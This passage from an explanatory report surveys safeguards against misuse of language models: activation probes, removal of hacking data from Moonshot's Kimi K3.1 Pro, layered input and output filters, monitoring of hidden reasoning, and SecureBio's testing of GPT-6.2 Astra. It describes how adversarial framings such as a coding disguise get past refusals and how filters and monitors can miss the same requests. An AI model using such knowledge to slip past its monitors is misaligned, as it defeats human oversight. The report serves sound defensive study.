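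The studies of open models suggest why a probe helps. Chua and colleagues found that a model can answer a request even when its internal signal of harm is strong, and a probe can use that signal to stop the reply. A probe should work less well on framings such as the coding disguise, which left the signal weak. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

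### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can also try to make a model less capable of the harmful task. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights introduced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming skills.

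Moonshot measured the effect by testing how well its models could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3.

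Removing training data limits what a model can do when it fails to refuse, but it doesn't teach the model when to refuse. Suppose an adversarial framing gets the model to attempt 40 of 100 forbidden hacking tasks. If these are as hard as the tasks in Moonshot's test, the version trained with the removed data would complete about 36 of them and the released version about 32. Both versions attempt 40, so the attack success rate might not change.

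This limit matters more when refusals are weak. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If K3.1 Pro refuses no more often than K3 did, almost anyone who asks can use its remaining skill.

The drop is probably small because hacking overlaps with programming. A model that is good at programming can find many software flaws without training on attacks. Data removal may work better for specialised facts that a model can't easily derive from general knowledge. It does little to prevent hate speech, because writing an insult takes only ordinary language.

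Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what was already available. On its own test, the cuts achieved this relative to other open models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, fewer than Kimi before the cuts but more than the released version. Some of the harm from the cuts falls on defenders, since the skills Moonshot tried to remove also help people find and fix flaws in their own software.

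Moonshot would accept that drawback because its model's weights can be downloaded. A company that runs its own model can put filters around it, monitor how people use it and update the safeguards. Downloaded weights don't include the filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. Refusal training remains in the weights, but further training can remove it. Data removal may be harder to reverse, because a user must collect the missing material before retraining the model on it.

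### Layered safeguards

Timm and colleagues recommend combining safeguards so that one can stop a request that another misses. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, so the choice of safeguards matters as much as the number. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that a model and its filter can fail on the same requests.

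The recommended filters check inputs and outputs separately, take the earlier conversation into account and can read common encodings. Probes on the model's activations can detect a harmful reply before the dangerous part appears. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that users don't see. This reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions, so a framing that controls the form of the answer may have less effect on it. It can't be the only check, though, because Ri and colleagues found that a model's reasoning was often a poor guide to whether it would refuse.

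The model itself is still one of the layers. Timm and colleagues advise training it to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules or redefine its role. They suggest deliberative alignment, since it can teach a model to reason about conflicting instructions. Recovery training and HARC could strengthen the same layer. Developers should test combinations of framings as well as single ones.

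Timm and colleagues based this advice on published defences and their own experience attacking models. They did not add or remove layers one at a time, so their clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show which layers are necessary. They attribute those results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

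A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that one safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that OpenAI supplied with its biological classifiers turned off. This version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier GPT-6 Astra versions tested the same way had not shown this weakness. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all such requests. A week after SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

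The filters had protected against the faulty refusals but would have hidden the fault from anyone who tested only the finished product. Testers need separate access to each layer to find such problems. The perfect score after the update is less informative, because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed.

OpenAI has also recently improved its models' own refusals of cyberattack requests. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 59% is surprisingly low, given that Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tests were different, but OpenAI's filter blocked most of their plain cyber requests, so it may have made up for weak refusals in their jailbreak search too.

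Layered safeguards need continual maintenance. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concludes that maintaining safeguards takes significant resources and that developers' incentives favour performance over security.

### Hate speech, privacy and fraud

Timm and colleagues write that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, and infer that a model with weak safeguards there is probably vulnerable elsewhere. Strong safeguards in those areas don't show that a model is well protected in others. A specialised filter can stop every attempt to get help with a weapon, while the model still depends on its own refusals when someone asks for a fraudulent email.

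The imbalance has practical causes. A single failure involving a weapon could do far more damage than a single insulting message, so developers can justify spending more and accepting more false alarms to prevent it. Weapons are also easier to separate from ordinary conversation, because few people need the restricted details of a chemical weapon, whereas many discuss prejudice, ask about a named person or write messages asking for money. Filtering such text for hate speech, privacy violations or fraud requires judging its purpose, and the conversation may not contain the facts needed to do that.

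The companies' publications largely fit this account. Cunningham and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says it added activation classifiers for cyberabuse to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the areas in which the company tracks dangerous capabilities. It does not list hate speech, privacy or fraud.

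Tests of the products give more mixed results. In the study by Li and colleagues, filters blocked very few of the plain harmful requests, so nearly all the outcomes depended on how the models themselves responded. But the filters on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 blocked everything that Naphade and colleagues sent, including prompts about hate speech, privacy and fraud. The filters may have been reacting to something the prompts had in common, but the result does show that a provider's filters can stop requests about topics other than weapons and cyberattacks.

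These categories also benefit from some of the newer training. Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on hate speech and private information as well as on illegal activity and erotic content. In the controlled comparison, malicious requests for hate speech had some of the larger safety gains. OpenAI also describes offline detection of misuse as part of its approach. This may suit fraud better than a filter, since a pattern across many messages can reveal a scheme that no single message would.

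Protection against hate speech, privacy violations and fraud doesn't depend on refusal training alone, but the other safeguards in these areas are less specialised, and the companies have published much less evidence about them. Anthropic's testers spent 1,736 hours attacking its filters with questions about weapons. A comparable test using requests for private information or help with fraud would show whether the protection extends to the categories where refusals are most uneven.
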